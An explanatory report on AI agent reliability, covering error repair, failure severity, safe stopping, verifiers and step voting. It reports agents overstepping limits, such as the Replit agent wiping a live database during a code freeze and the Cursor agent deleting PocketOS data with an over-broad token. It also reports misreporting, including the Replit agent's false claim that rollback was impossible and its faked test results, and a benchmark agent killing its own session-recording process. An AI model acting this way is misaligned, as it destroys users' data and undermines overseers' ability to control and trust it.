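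Dokme and colleagues tested what kind of help an agent needs. They saved 129 states that followed natural errors and had up to 12 models continue from each one under four conditions. The models made 1,437 attempts in total under each condition.

| Help given to the agent | Runs that corrected the error |
|---|---|
| None | 28 (2%) |
| A notice that an earlier action was wrong | 33 (2%) |
| The location of the wrong action | 33 (2%) |
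| A description of the error and guidance on repairing it | 151 (11%) |

Telling an agent about its error effectively sets d to 1, yet the agents still corrected almost nothing. Tyen and colleagues found that models could correct a faulty puzzle solution once they knew where the mistake was. But a model can just rewrite a puzzle solution, whereas an agent that has changed the wrong customer's account has to find actions that reverse the change. Most of the agents seem to have known about the error but lacked a way to repair it.

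These rates include 15 errors that no available action could fix and 57 for which the researchers found no fix but couldn't rule one out. Another 57 errors had a known fix, but even with guidance, the best model completed only 54% of recoveries from them in the two environments where it ran. In a separate analysis of 30 runs, the researchers looked for the point at which a fix became impossible. In all nine cases where they could identify it exactly, that point was the wrong action itself, so faster detection would not have helped. Another 14 errors could still be fixed at the end of the run.

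Bang and colleagues tested whether agents can return to an earlier state. They took successful desktop runs, stopped each partway through, and had a model take actions that led the run off course. The agent had up to ten steps to return to the state where the run was stopped. The researchers then replayed the rest of the original actions, and the agent passed if the replay completed the task and the screen matched.

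Without instructions to go back, agents rarely did, and EvoCUA-32B succeeded less than 1% of the time. Explicit instructions raised success rates by about 18 percentage points on average, which suggests that some agents can go back but don't by default. But the test is harsh on agents without those instructions, because an agent that reaches the goal by a different route still fails. The replay assumes that the earlier state has been restored.

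### Repairs that do harm

Repair can make a run fail that would otherwise have succeeded. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this by copying runs at a chosen point, repairing one copy and leaving the other alone. The agent did household tasks in a text-based simulation, and in some runs the researchers showed it an outdated description of its surroundings. The repair was an extra command to look around.

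| What the agent had seen | Failures turned into successes | Successes turned into failures |
|---|---|---|
| An outdated description | 17 of 106 | 10 of 106 |
| A correct description | 2 of 106 | 6 of 106 |

The repair caused a net gain of seven successes when the description was outdated and a net loss of four when it was correct. Repairing every run would therefore increase successes only if more than 4/11, or 36%, of the descriptions were outdated. Both net effects are uncertain because their confidence intervals include zero.

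Asking the agent to replan without looking around did worse. In a separate set of 67 tasks, replanning alone lowered success by 14.9 percentage points when the description was correct and raised it by 1.5 points when the description was outdated. New information doesn't fully explain why looking around worked better. Of ten tasks rescued by the extra look, eight also succeeded when the researchers hid its result from the agent.

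The one-chance formula can include harmful repairs. Let a be the false-alarm rate, as before, and w the chance that an unnecessary repair leaves behind an error that the agent never fixes. Then

h = q(1 − dr) + (1 − q)aw

An agent with a step accuracy of 99% that detects 90% of its errors and repairs 90% of those has an 83% chance of completing 100 steps with no lasting error, provided its repairs never do harm. If it also raises a false alarm at 5% of correct steps and one in ten of the resulting repairs does harm, the chance drops to 50%. At a false-alarm rate of about 8%, the chance is 37%, the same as if the agent never repaired anything.

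A harness can limit the harm by attempting repairs only when they are likely to help. Xiao and colleagues trained a small statistical model to predict when looking around would help. It intervened in 16% of 300 test runs, rescuing 11 and harming two, which raised the success rate from 70.3% to 73.3%. It never intervened when the description was correct. A policy that intervened about as often but looked only for signs of a wrong description raised success by 2 points, a difference from the model's gain that is within the margin of error.

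Bang and colleagues also argue that poor recovery can derail a run. When they added a recovery procedure to four agents, success rose for two and fell for two. EvoCUA-32B fell from 54.9% to 51.6%, but with only two runs per setting and a spread of more than four points, that drop could easily be due to chance. Their examples do show how a bad repair causes new errors. One agent treated an open font menu as restored and tried to scroll through it while a terminal window was covering the screen.

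Agents may also undo a successful repair. In one of Dokme and colleagues' environments, agents given guidance corrected an error at some point in 84 runs but undid the correction in 13 of them. Even when the harness made the correction, agents undid it at least once in 20 of 180 runs. A developer who measures r immediately after a repair will therefore overestimate it.

### Repairs on a limited budget

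The formulas so far put no limit on the steps that repair can add to a task. Suppose a task needs 40 steps and the agent gets 5% of them wrong. It notices every error, and each repair attempt takes five extra steps. It can keep trying until its spare steps run out, and its repairs cause no new errors.

| Spare steps | Repair attempts available | Success if half of attempts work | Success if every attempt works |
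|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 13% | 13% |
| 10 | 2 | 40% | 68% |
| 20 | 4 | 64% | 95% |
| 40 | 8 | 90% | over 99% |

The agent would always succeed with either repair procedure if it had unlimited steps. With 20 spare steps, its success rate is 31 percentage points lower under the less effective procedure, because each failed attempt leaves fewer steps for dealing with the next error. A recovery rate measured with many spare steps will therefore be too high for an agent that has few.

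Weak agents can use many model calls for each error they repair. In two of Dokme and colleagues' environments, the median guided run on errors with a known fix took 7 to 12 calls, depending on the model. Counting failed attempts, however, GPT-6.1-sol used 21 calls per complete recovery and Llama-3.3-70B used 415. An agent that recovers as rarely as Llama-3.3-70B would do better to stop early and ask for help.

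### Recovery with human help

A person can detect the error, repair it, or do both. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction. But people had intervened in over half of the four- to eight-hour tasks it completed successfully, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

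Such a success rate describes the agent and its supervisors together. If they completed 80% of the tasks and half of those successes involved human help, the agent might have completed only 40% alone. It could have completed more, since some interventions may have saved time rather than rescued a failing task. To estimate r for the agent itself, a developer needs to record what each intervention changed and whether the agent could have continued without it.

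Human help also depends on the agent reporting its errors, unless someone is watching the whole run. In Dokme and colleagues' customer-service tasks, GPT-6.1-sol reported the error to the user in 74% of runs without guidance. No other model did so in more than 6% of runs, even after a notice that something was wrong. Asking the user before making a correction also adds calls. GPT-6.1-sol's complete recoveries took a median of 15 calls when it was instructed to ask first, compared with 11 when it had no instructions and usually reported the fix afterwards.

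## Severity of the failures that remain

Suppose agent A fails in 10% of its runs and agent B in 30%. Each of B's failures costs 1 unit, roughly the price of a wasted run. Nine in ten of A's failures also cost 1 unit, but the tenth costs 1,000 because A has deleted something that nobody can restore. A's expected loss per run is

0.1 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1,000) ≈ 10.1

and B's is 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. By survival probability A is the better agent, at 90% against 70%, yet it loses about 34 times as much per run.

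A also completes more tasks, which could make up for this. If a success is worth V units, A's extra successes add 0.2V per run, so A is the better choice only when V is above 49. Below that, a company should prefer the other agent, even though it fails three times as often.

### Defining risk

Kaplan and Garrick's *On the Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981) gives the classic definition of risk. In their account, a risk analysis answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. The answer is a list of triplets, each with a scenario, its probability and its damage. Adding up the probabilities from the worst scenario downwards gives a curve of the chance of losing at least a given amount. Agent A has a 10% chance of losing at least 1 unit and a 1% chance of losing 1,000, while agent B has a 30% chance of losing at least 1 unit and no chance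 of losing 1,000.

Kaplan and Garrick objected to defining risk as probability times consequence, because the product equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. Expected loss is a useful summary of the risk curve, but it has the same defect. Aviation regulators avoid this by setting a separate limit for each class of severity. Their target for catastrophic failures is less than one per billion flight hours, and they allow minor failures far more often.

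Failure mode and effects analysis, which the US military introduced in the late 1940s, is a routine way to list possible failures. Analysts write down how each part of a system could fail and what would follow. In the common version, they score every failure mode from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the three scores to get a "risk priority number". Here are two invented failure modes for an office agent.

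| Failure mode | Severity | Frequency | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formats a report wrongly | 2 | 8 | 5 | 80 |
| Deletes the customer database | 10 | 1 | 7 | 70 |

The badly formatted report gets the higher priority. However, the scores are ordinal, so they show order but not the size of the differences. A failure with a severity of 10 is worse than one with a severity of 2, but not necessarily five times as bad, and it could cost 100,000 times as much. Changing the 10 to a 12 would preserve the order of severities but reverse the priorities. In 2019, the American and German car industries replaced the product of the scores in their joint handbook with a lookup table that gives severity the most weight.

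Multiplication is fine when the numbers are actual probabilities and losses. If a failure mode occurs with probability q per step, its expected loss per step is q(1 − dr) times its severity. This formula also accounts for repair, which the three scores leave out.

### Scoring compliance and harm

Rabanser and colleagues measure severity with two scores. An AI judge (GPT-4o) reads each run and looks for broken rules, such as refunding the wrong amount or opening an account without checking the customer's identity. Compliance is the share of runs with no violation. For the harm score, each run with a violation gets a weight according to its worst one: 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. The harm score is 1 minus the average weight, so higher is better. They combine the two as

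safety = 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm score)

The researchers credit this product of probability and severity to Kaplan and Garrick, who argued against reducing risk to it. The weights also have the same weakness as the risk priority number, because they count one high-severity violation as equal to four low-severity ones. If a wrong refund of a few dollars is low severity and the loss of a database is high, the true ratio of harm is far larger than four. The formula is also lenient in counting scores of 6 to 8 out of 10 as medium, since the judge's instructions describe them as high severity and give exposed personal data as an example.

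Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability average because violations are a "tail phenomenon". An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still get a good average. They recommend treating safety as a hard constraint instead. Their reason is good, but their safety score has the same problem. The agent in their example would score 0.99, the same as an agent that commits a low-severity violation in 4% of runs.

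The paper describes its safety results in words, and the accompanying dashboard, Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, has numbers for individual models. The table uses the dashboard's *Claude 3 Haiku*, *Claude 3.5 Haiku*, *GPT-5.2* and *GPT-5.2 (xhigh)* pages, which report results on τ-bench, a simulation of airline customer service. The pages come from different editions of the dashboard, so small differences between models mean little.

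| Model | Tasks solved | Compliance | Harm score | Safety | Overall reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 42.3% | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.2 (xhigh) | 67.7% | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.81 |

Claude 3 Haiku broke a rule in 64% of its runs and GPT-5.2 in about 5%, but the violations that remained were not clearly milder. A harm score of 0.38 means an average weight of 0.62, which is between medium and high. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of most violations as low to moderate. The table also shows that overall reliability can hide differences in rule-breaking, since Claude 3 Haiku scores slightly higher on it than Claude 3.5 Haiku despite breaking rules about twice as often.

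The violations that better models still commit might be milder, but there are too few to tell. Princeton University's *Safety on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists an agent with compliance of 0.97 and a harm score of 0.25, the worst among the 11 safest agents. The study ran each of 26 tasks five times, so that score rests on about four of 130 runs. On GAIA, a benchmark of research questions, the 11 safest agents all had compliance of at least 0.98, according to Princeton University's *Safety on GAIA*.

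### Harm in runs that succeed

An agent can do damage even while completing its task. Rahman and colleagues looked for such damage in the 2,518 runs behind TRAVERSE, including those that passed their tests. An AI judge read each run and decided whether suspicious actions were necessary for the task, whether they were reversible, and whether the agent had acknowledged the risk.

The judge found 65 unsafe actions. None was necessary, 75% were irreversible, and in 97% of cases the agent acknowledged no risk. The most common were overwriting files (19), deleting data (17) and destroying databases (13). Many happened late in long runs, when an agent ran short of disk space or other resources and cleared something to keep going. One agent deleted the packages installed in its own environment. Another killed the process that was recording its session, and the benchmark still scored the task as solved.

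It is unclear how often solved runs include irreversible, destructive actions. One judge found them in 3 of roughly 1,150 solved runs, and another found them in 14. The total of 65 could also be too low or too high. Rahman and colleagues report that a simple search for dangerous commands would have missed 77% of the unsafe actions, which seems inconsistent with their use of a keyword scan to find the candidates.

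Of the unsafe actions, 54% were on steps that the annotators had labelled correct. Those labels record whether a step moves the task away from a solution, and deleting someone else's files may not do so. An agent could therefore have 100% step accuracy and 100% survival probability and still destroy data.

Harm therefore needs its own event in the model. Let g be the chance per step that the agent does lasting damage outside its task, such as deleting a file or paying an invoice twice after a retry. Over N steps it does so Ng times on average, and

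expected loss = (1 − S_N) × cost of a failed task + Ng × average cost of the damage

The two terms can be added even if harm is more common in failed runs, because averages add whether or not the events are related. The earlier formula, (1 − S_N) × M, works only if every harmful action also makes the run fail.

The audited runs contain about 75,000 steps, so g was about one in 1,200. The agents failed around 1,370 tasks, or 21 for every unsafe action. If the average unsafe action causes a greater loss than 21 failed tasks, most of the expected loss comes from harm. Damage in a benchmark's disposable environment causes no real loss, but deleting a single production database could easily exceed the loss from 21 failed tasks.

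### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. Replit is an online development platform. According to his posts at the time, Lemkin had declared a code freeze and repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without permission. On the ninth day, the agent ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent wrote that it had ignored the freeze and had panicked on seeing empty query results.

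The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. He tried one anyway and recovered the data. He said the agent had invented records for about 4,000 people and misreported test results earlier in the project. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the platform would automatically separate development databases from live ones and add a planning mode in which the agent can't change code.

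The deletion did much less damage than it might have, but only because Lemkin didn't believe the agent. An agent's report on how bad its error is can be as wrong as the action itself. Rabanser and colleagues argue that tests of harm severity could have revealed the risk before release. Such tests would have to be large, since an event that happens once in 1,000 runs has only a 12% chance of appearing in 130 runs.

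The outcome was worse on April 24, 2026, when the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Most of what is public comes from the founder, Jer Crane. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* describes how it happened. The agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a problem with its login credentials. It tried to fix this itself with an access token that was meant for a limited purpose but had broad permissions at Railway, the company's cloud provider. One call to Railway, with no confirmation step, deleted a storage volume that also held the backups.

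The deletion took nine seconds. Kamel (2026) reported four days later, in *Claude-Powered AI Coding Tool Wipes Entire Company Database In Nine Seconds*, that the outage lasted about 30 hours and that staff rebuilt records from payment histories and email confirmations. PocketOS recovered a backup that was months old. HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database* put the loss at an estimated three months of data. Some rental firms couldn't find the bookings of customers who had come to collect a car.

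When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it listed the rules it had broken. It had therefore identified its errors fully, but too late to help. The size of the loss depended mostly on the token's permissions, the missing confirmation step and the location of the backups. If recent backups had been stored elsewhere, PocketOS might have recovered from the same wrong call in an afternoon. Severity therefore depends on the environment as well as the agent, so a company can't infer it from a benchmark that ran the agent in a different environment.

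A similar case followed PocketOS. In *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, Antipov (2026) reported in July that Claude Opus 5 had wiped a live database that it mistook for a test one. The agent reported its mistake, but backups restored only part of the data. These cases show that severe failures happen, but not how often, because nobody knows how many similar runs ended without damage.

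### Are the remaining failures worse than average?

Agents notice errors that produce an error message much more often than errors that don't. If they catch the loud errors and miss the quiet ones, the failures that remain could be worse than the original errors. Whether they are depends on which errors cost more. Let v be the chance that an error stays unrepaired, 1 − dr, which differs between kinds of error. Then

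average severity of remaining errors = average severity of all errors + Cov(severity, v) / average v

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when severe errors are more likely than mild ones to stay unrepaired. The remaining errors are more severe on average than all errors taken together only when the covariance is positive.

In a hypothetical example, half of an agent's errors come with an error message and half are plausible wrong values. The agent detects about 88% of the first kind and 44% of the second, which are the rates from Kraishan's tests of faulty tools after subtracting lucky guesses. It repairs 90% of the errors it detects.

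| Cost of each error | Average severity before repair | Average severity of remaining errors | Expected loss per original error after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet 10, loud 1 | 5.5 | 7.7 | 3.1 |
| Quiet 1, loud 10 | 5.5 | 3.3 | 1.3 |

After detection, the remaining errors are more severe on average in the top row and less severe in the bottom row. The expected loss falls from 5.5 in both rows, so a rise in average severity is not a reason to detect fewer errors.

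The TRAVERSE audit gives some support to the top row, since the agents almost never acknowledged the risk of their unsafe actions but eventually acknowledged 61.5% of their first mistakes. The two figures aren't directly comparable, though, because recognizing a risk before acting is different from noticing a mistake afterwards. The database deletions are evidence against the top row, because they were among the easiest errors to notice that an agent can make.

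The link between an error's severity and its chance of remaining uncorrected probably depends more on repair than on detection. Three quarters of the unsafe actions were irreversible. As repair improves, the failures that remain are mostly irreversible, as in the earlier example of an agent that learned to repair every ordinary error. The remaining failures are therefore likely to be worse than average, even if severe errors are no harder to detect than mild ones.

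Some errors also become more severe the longer they go unnoticed. An agent that overcharges 50 customers a day does ten times as much damage in ten days as in one. Severity estimates for such errors have to account for detection, because a slower check increases both the damage each error does and the number of errors that remain.

### Average loss and the worst runs

A buyer can't tell from the average loss how bad a bad run will be. We can compare agents A and B with a third agent, C, that never fails but needs about 10.1 units of human checking in every run. Expected shortfall, also called conditional value at risk, is a common tail measure. It is the average loss over the worst runs, such as the worst 5%.

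| Agent | Runs without failure | Average loss | 99th percentile of loss | Average of worst 5% | Average of worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10.1 | 1 | 201 | 1,000 |
| B | 70% | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 100% | 10.1 | 10.1 | 10.1 | 10.1 |

A and C have the same average loss, but only A can lose 1,000 units in one run. The 99th percentile doesn't reflect that loss, because exactly 99% of A's runs lose 1 unit or less. By that measure, A even looks safer than C. The average of the worst runs shows the difference because it includes losses beyond the cut-off.

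The right measure depends on how large a loss the company can afford. A large firm that runs an agent thousands of times a day and could easily pay for a loss of 1,000 units can use the average loss. If a single such loss would close the company, the chance of having at least one matters more. That chance can be calculated from the survival formula, with runs in place of steps. If each run has a 1% chance of a severe failure, the company is more likely than not to have had one by run 69.

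Both the average and the tail measures are easy to underestimate from a small test. About 99% of A's expected loss comes from 1% of its runs. A test of 100 runs has a 37% chance of including no severe failure. The estimate of A's average loss would then be about 0.09, less than a third of B's, and A would wrongly appear to be the better agent.

### Stopping as an outcome of its own

An agent that recognizes it is in trouble can stop and hand the task to a person. The task is unfinished, but nothing has gone wrong, so the run is neither a success nor a failure. Counting stops as failures penalizes an agent for being careful, and counting them as successes gives a perfect score to an agent that always stops.

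Suppose agent A gets a rule that stops 90% of the runs that would have ended in a severe failure, and mistakenly stops 10% of all other runs. Each stop takes 2 units of a person's time.

| Outcome | Without stopping | With the rule | Stopping 10% of runs at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 90% | 81% | 81% |
| Safe stop | 0% | 10.8% | 10% |
| Minor failure | 9% | 8.1% | 8.1% |
| Severe failure | 1% | 0.1% | 0.9% |
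| Expected loss | 10.1 | 1.3 | 9.3 |

The rule reduces the expected loss by 87% but lowers the success rate by nine percentage points, so an agent using it would score worse on a benchmark that counts only successes. Stopping at random lowers the success rate by just as much and barely reduces the expected loss. The value of stopping therefore depends on whether the agent can tell dangerous runs from ordinary ones.

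Current agents may not be good at recognizing their own failures. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their confidence after each task, and on τ-bench most models' ratings separated successes from failures no better than chance. A harness could stop an agent before certain kinds of action, such as deleting a storage volume, regardless of the agent's confidence.

The right threshold depends on severity. If a success is worth V, a failure costs M and a stop costs c, continuing is better than stopping when the chance of failure is below

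(V + c) / (V + M)

With V = 10 and c = 1, an agent that can only waste a run (M = 1) should never stop. If a failure does far more damage (M = 1,000), the agent should stop once the chance of failure exceeds 1.1%. An agent that uses one confidence threshold for every action will therefore stop too often before harmless actions or too rarely before dangerous ones.

Stopping isn't always safe, either. The website agent could have stopped at any step without harming anyone, but an agent that stops after charging a customer's card and before booking the flight leaves the customer worse off. It has to finish the booking or refund the payment first, and if it can do neither, the run counts as a failure.

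## External verification of steps and results

Agents miss many of their own errors, so developers often have an external verifier check the work. The verifier can be a test, another program, a second model or a person. If the agent has to wait for approval before building on a step, it can discard a rejected step and try again.

### Redoing rejected steps

On each attempt, the agent gets the step right with probability p. The verifier rejects a wrong step with probability d, the detection rate, and a right one with probability a, the false-alarm rate. The chance that an attempt is right and gets accepted is therefore p(1 − a), and the chance that it is wrong and gets accepted is (1 − p)(1 − d). If the agent keeps trying until the verifier accepts, the accepted step is right with probability

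p′ = p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)(1 − d)]

The denominator is the chance that the verifier accepts an attempt, so 1 divided by it is the average number of attempts per step.

With p = 0.99, d = 0.9 and a = 0.05, p′ is 0.9405/0.9415, or 0.9989. The chance of surviving 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%, and the agent makes only about 6% more attempts.

The formula is simpler in terms of odds. Before verification, the odds that a step is right are p/(1 − p), here 99 to 1. If the verifier accepts the step, those odds are multiplied by (1 − a)/(1 − d), here 9.5. A verifier therefore improves accuracy only if d is larger than a.

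| Detection d | False alarms a | Accepted step is right | Survival over 100 steps | Attempts per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No verifier | – | 0.9900 | 37% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9900 | 37% | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.9947 | 59% | 1.06 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9980 | 82% | 2.02 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.9989 | 90% | 1.06 |
| 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.9999 | 99% | 1.06 |

A verifier that rejects half of all steps at random doubles the work without making the accepted steps more accurate. When detection is good, false alarms mostly add work. At a detection rate of d = 0.9, raising the false-alarm rate a from 5% to 50% nearly doubles the attempts but lowers survival only from 90% to 82%.

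In the one-chance model, an agent that noticed 90% of its errors and repaired half of those completed 100 steps only 58% of the time. Redoing steps works better because a rejected step leaves nothing to repair, so the recovery rate is close to 1. But this works only if the agent can discard the step.

The formula also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of being right. An agent that has misread an instruction will probably misread it again, and each retry then gives the verifier another chance to accept a wrong answer.

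### Why retries can't remove wrong acceptances

The same reasoning applies to whole tasks. Let A be the chance that the verifier accepts an attempt. If the agent has n attempts and submits the first one accepted, it submits a right answer with probability

S(n) = p′ × [1 − (1 − A)ⁿ]

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves this result and extends it to attempts by several models. More attempts bring the bracket closer to 1, but p′ doesn't depend on n, so the success rate can never exceed p′.

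Suppose an agent solves a hard task 30% of the time, and the verifier rejects 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones.

| Attempts allowed | At least one attempt is right | Agent submits a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 27% |
| 2 | 51% | 43% |
| 5 | 83% | 61% |
| 10 | 97% | 66% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 66% |

With ten attempts, the agent almost certainly produces a right answer, but a third of the time it submits a wrong one that the verifier accepted before reaching a right one.

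With a single attempt, the verifier lowers success from 30% to 27%, because it rejects some correct answers and the agent can't try again. Iyengar found a larger drop in real data on software repair. When the agent had one attempt, submitting only the code changes that a model rated at least 50% likely to be correct cut success from 32.5% to 25.1%. The best policy used no verifier for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two and a stricter one for four or more.

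Simple programs also raise false alarms. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) gives the example of a widely used program for scoring school mathematics problems. The program searches for "The answer is" followed by a number, so it marks many right answers wrong because they are worded differently.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied how an imperfect verifier limits the benefit of retries. They had models write at least 200 solutions to each problem in HumanEval, a set of programming exercises. They accepted solutions that passed the original tests, then used a much larger set of tests to determine which of these were correct. Some weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries, because too many of their accepted solutions were wrong.

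They also gave each accepted correct solution one point and deducted up to eight points for each accepted incorrect one. The best number of attempts was often below ten, and sometimes zero, even with no penalty for making more attempts. More attempts can lower the score because tasks differ in difficulty. The agent usually gets a solution to an easy task accepted early, so the tasks left after several rejections are mostly hard, and an accepted solution to a hard task is more likely to be wrong.

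For example, suppose an agent solves half its tasks 80% of the time and the other half 5% of the time, and uses the verifier from the table. An answer accepted on the first attempt is right 77% of the time, compared with 57% on the second, 37% on the third and 21% on the fifth. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the agent should give up after two attempts.

The same problem can affect training data. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives the formula for p′ for the case without false alarms and notes that heavy sampling lets more solutions to very hard problems into a training set. Those solutions are the most likely to be wrong despite passing the check.

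### Better models make errors that are harder to catch

Stroebl and colleagues found that accepted solutions from weaker models are wrong more often. Iyengar's analysis of their published data appears to show the opposite, because the original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong solutions from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31% of those from GPT-4o.

The findings are compatible because one concerns the share of wrong solutions that pass, and the other concerns the share of accepted solutions that are wrong. Suppose the weak model gets 10% of solutions right and the strong one 90%. With these pass rates, 12% of the weak model's accepted solutions are wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's. The strong model produces far fewer wrong solutions, but each is more likely to pass, presumably because it is nearly right.

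The detection rate therefore depends on the agent as well as the verifier. If a developer switches to a better model and keeps the same tests, p will rise but d will fall, which will cancel part of the expected gain. A verifier that gives scores is easier to adjust because its pass threshold can be reset for each model. Iyengar compared two models' wrong answers using 19 such verifiers. With a fixed threshold, the stronger model's wrong answers passed more often than the weaker model's on 16 of them. With the threshold reset for each model so that 90% of its right answers passed, the stronger model's wrong answers passed more often on only nine.

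### Errors that every verifier misses

If one verifier misses 10% of errors, a second that errs independently should reduce the share to 1%, and a third to 0.1%. But verifiers tend to miss the same errors. Let β be the share of errors that no verifier can detect, and v the chance that a given verifier misses any other error. With m verifiers, the share of errors that pass all of them is

β + (1 − β)v^m

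which never falls below β.

The table is based on an assumed step accuracy of 99%. Each verifier misses 10% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of correct steps, and the agent redoes a step if any verifier flags it. In the last column, half of the errors that each verifier misses are errors that no verifier can detect, so β is 5%.

| Verifiers | Attempts per step | 100-step survival, independent misses | 100-step survival, 5% of errors invisible |
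|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.06 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 1.12 | 99% | 94% |
| 3 | 1.18 | 99.9% | 94% |
| 10 | 1.69 | nearly 100% | 92% |

When some errors are undetectable to every verifier, a third verifier adds nothing, and ten are worse than two. False alarms from the ten verifiers make the agent redo many correct steps, and each new attempt can introduce another undetectable error.

Measurements show that different models' mistakes are strongly correlated. Iyengar analysed eight AI judges' verdicts on 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems. On average, a judge accepted 51% of them. At least six of the eight judges accepted the same wrong answer in a third of cases, compared with about 15% if their mistakes had been independent.

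Asking more judges therefore barely helped. Taking the majority of nine judgements instead of a single one raised the acceptance rate from 93.1% to 95.5% for right answers, but also from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong ones, so acceptance multiplied the odds that an answer was right by 1.79 instead of 1.84. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, however, majority voting cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised final success by 4.8 percentage points when the agent had 64 candidate answers. Majority voting makes the more common verdict on an answer more likely to win, so it increases errors on answers that most judges get wrong.

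Models that produce answers also tend to fail on the same problems. Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B each solved 38 of 128 mathematics problems less than 5% of the time. If their failures were independent, splitting the attempts evenly between them would have raised the success rate by five percentage points, but the actual gain was 1.6. In SWE-bench Verified, 26 of the 500 software repairs were not solved by any of the 175 agent systems that had tried them.

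A verifier is more useful when it has evidence the agent lacked. In the website run, a second model would have seen the same blank output and could easily have made the same assumption, but a one-line program that printed the current folder would have exposed the error.

### Voting on each step

An agent can check an answer by attempting the task several times and choosing the most common result. In 1956, John von Neumann showed how to build reliable machines from unreliable components by running several copies of a component and passing on the majority's output. If each of three copies is wrong with probability q, independently of the others, the majority is wrong with probability 3q² − 2q³, so an error rate of 0.2% falls to about 0.0012%. The component that counts the votes can also fail, which limits the reliability of the whole machine.

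Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used a more efficient voting rule in a system called MAKER. For each step, the system keeps asking a model for an answer until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. In the worst case, all the wrong votes go to the same alternative. The right answer then wins with probability

pᵏ / [pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ]

This is the solution to the gambler's ruin problem, in which two players start with k coins each and bet one coin a round until one has none left. A player who wins each round with probability p takes all the coins with the probability above. Voting raises the odds, p/(1 − p), to the power k.

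The survival probability for a task of N steps is this expression raised to the power N. The table shows the results for p = 0.998 and 1,048,575 steps.

| Required lead k | Wrong decisions | Average votes per step | Chance of no error in the whole task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 500 | 1.0 | effectively 0 |
| 2 | 1 in 249,000 | 2.0 | 1.5% |
| 3 | 1 in 124 million | 3.0 | 99.2% |
| 4 | 1 in 62 billion | 4.0 | 99.998% |

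Requiring one answer to lead by two votes produces a third as many errors as taking the majority of three votes. It also uses about two votes per step instead of three, because it adds votes only when answers disagree. Each additional vote of required lead allows a task about 500 times as long with the same chance of success, so the number of votes per step grows only with the logarithm of the task's length.

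### A million steps without an error

Meyerson and colleagues tested the rule on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1 mini, an inexpensive model that doesn't write out long reasoning before it answers, and required a lead of three votes. The system completed every move correctly.

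Several features of the task made this possible. Every prompt contained the full strategy, so the model never had to plan. Apart from that, the prompt gave only the current position and the previous move, and the model had to return the next move and the resulting position. The steps were tiny and almost identical, with an error rate of around one in 1,000 for responses of normal length. Each step had only one right answer in a fixed format, so the system could count votes by exact match. The researchers acknowledge that a short computer program can also solve the puzzle, but they wanted to test whether models could carry out a known plan over a very long run.

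The errors also had to be close to independent, so the system discarded any response that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. The researchers had noticed that models tend to write at length when their reasoning is confused, and about one in ten responses longer than 700 tokens was wrong. Discarding these responses did little for average accuracy because they were rare. It mainly reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. With independent errors, this would have happened on one or two steps in the whole task, but without the filters it happened much more often.

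One step needed 18 votes before the right move won. If the error rate were 0.2% at every step, a vote that long would be almost impossible even in a million steps, so the model must have been unusually bad at that step. The researchers found no apparent reason for this.

Such steps matter because voting works only if the right answer is more likely than any wrong one. Suppose the model gets one step right 40% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. If an answer needs a lead of three votes to win, voting picks the right one 23% of the time, and with a lead of ten, less than 2% of the time. A single step like this would probably ruin the run, even if the other million steps were reliable.

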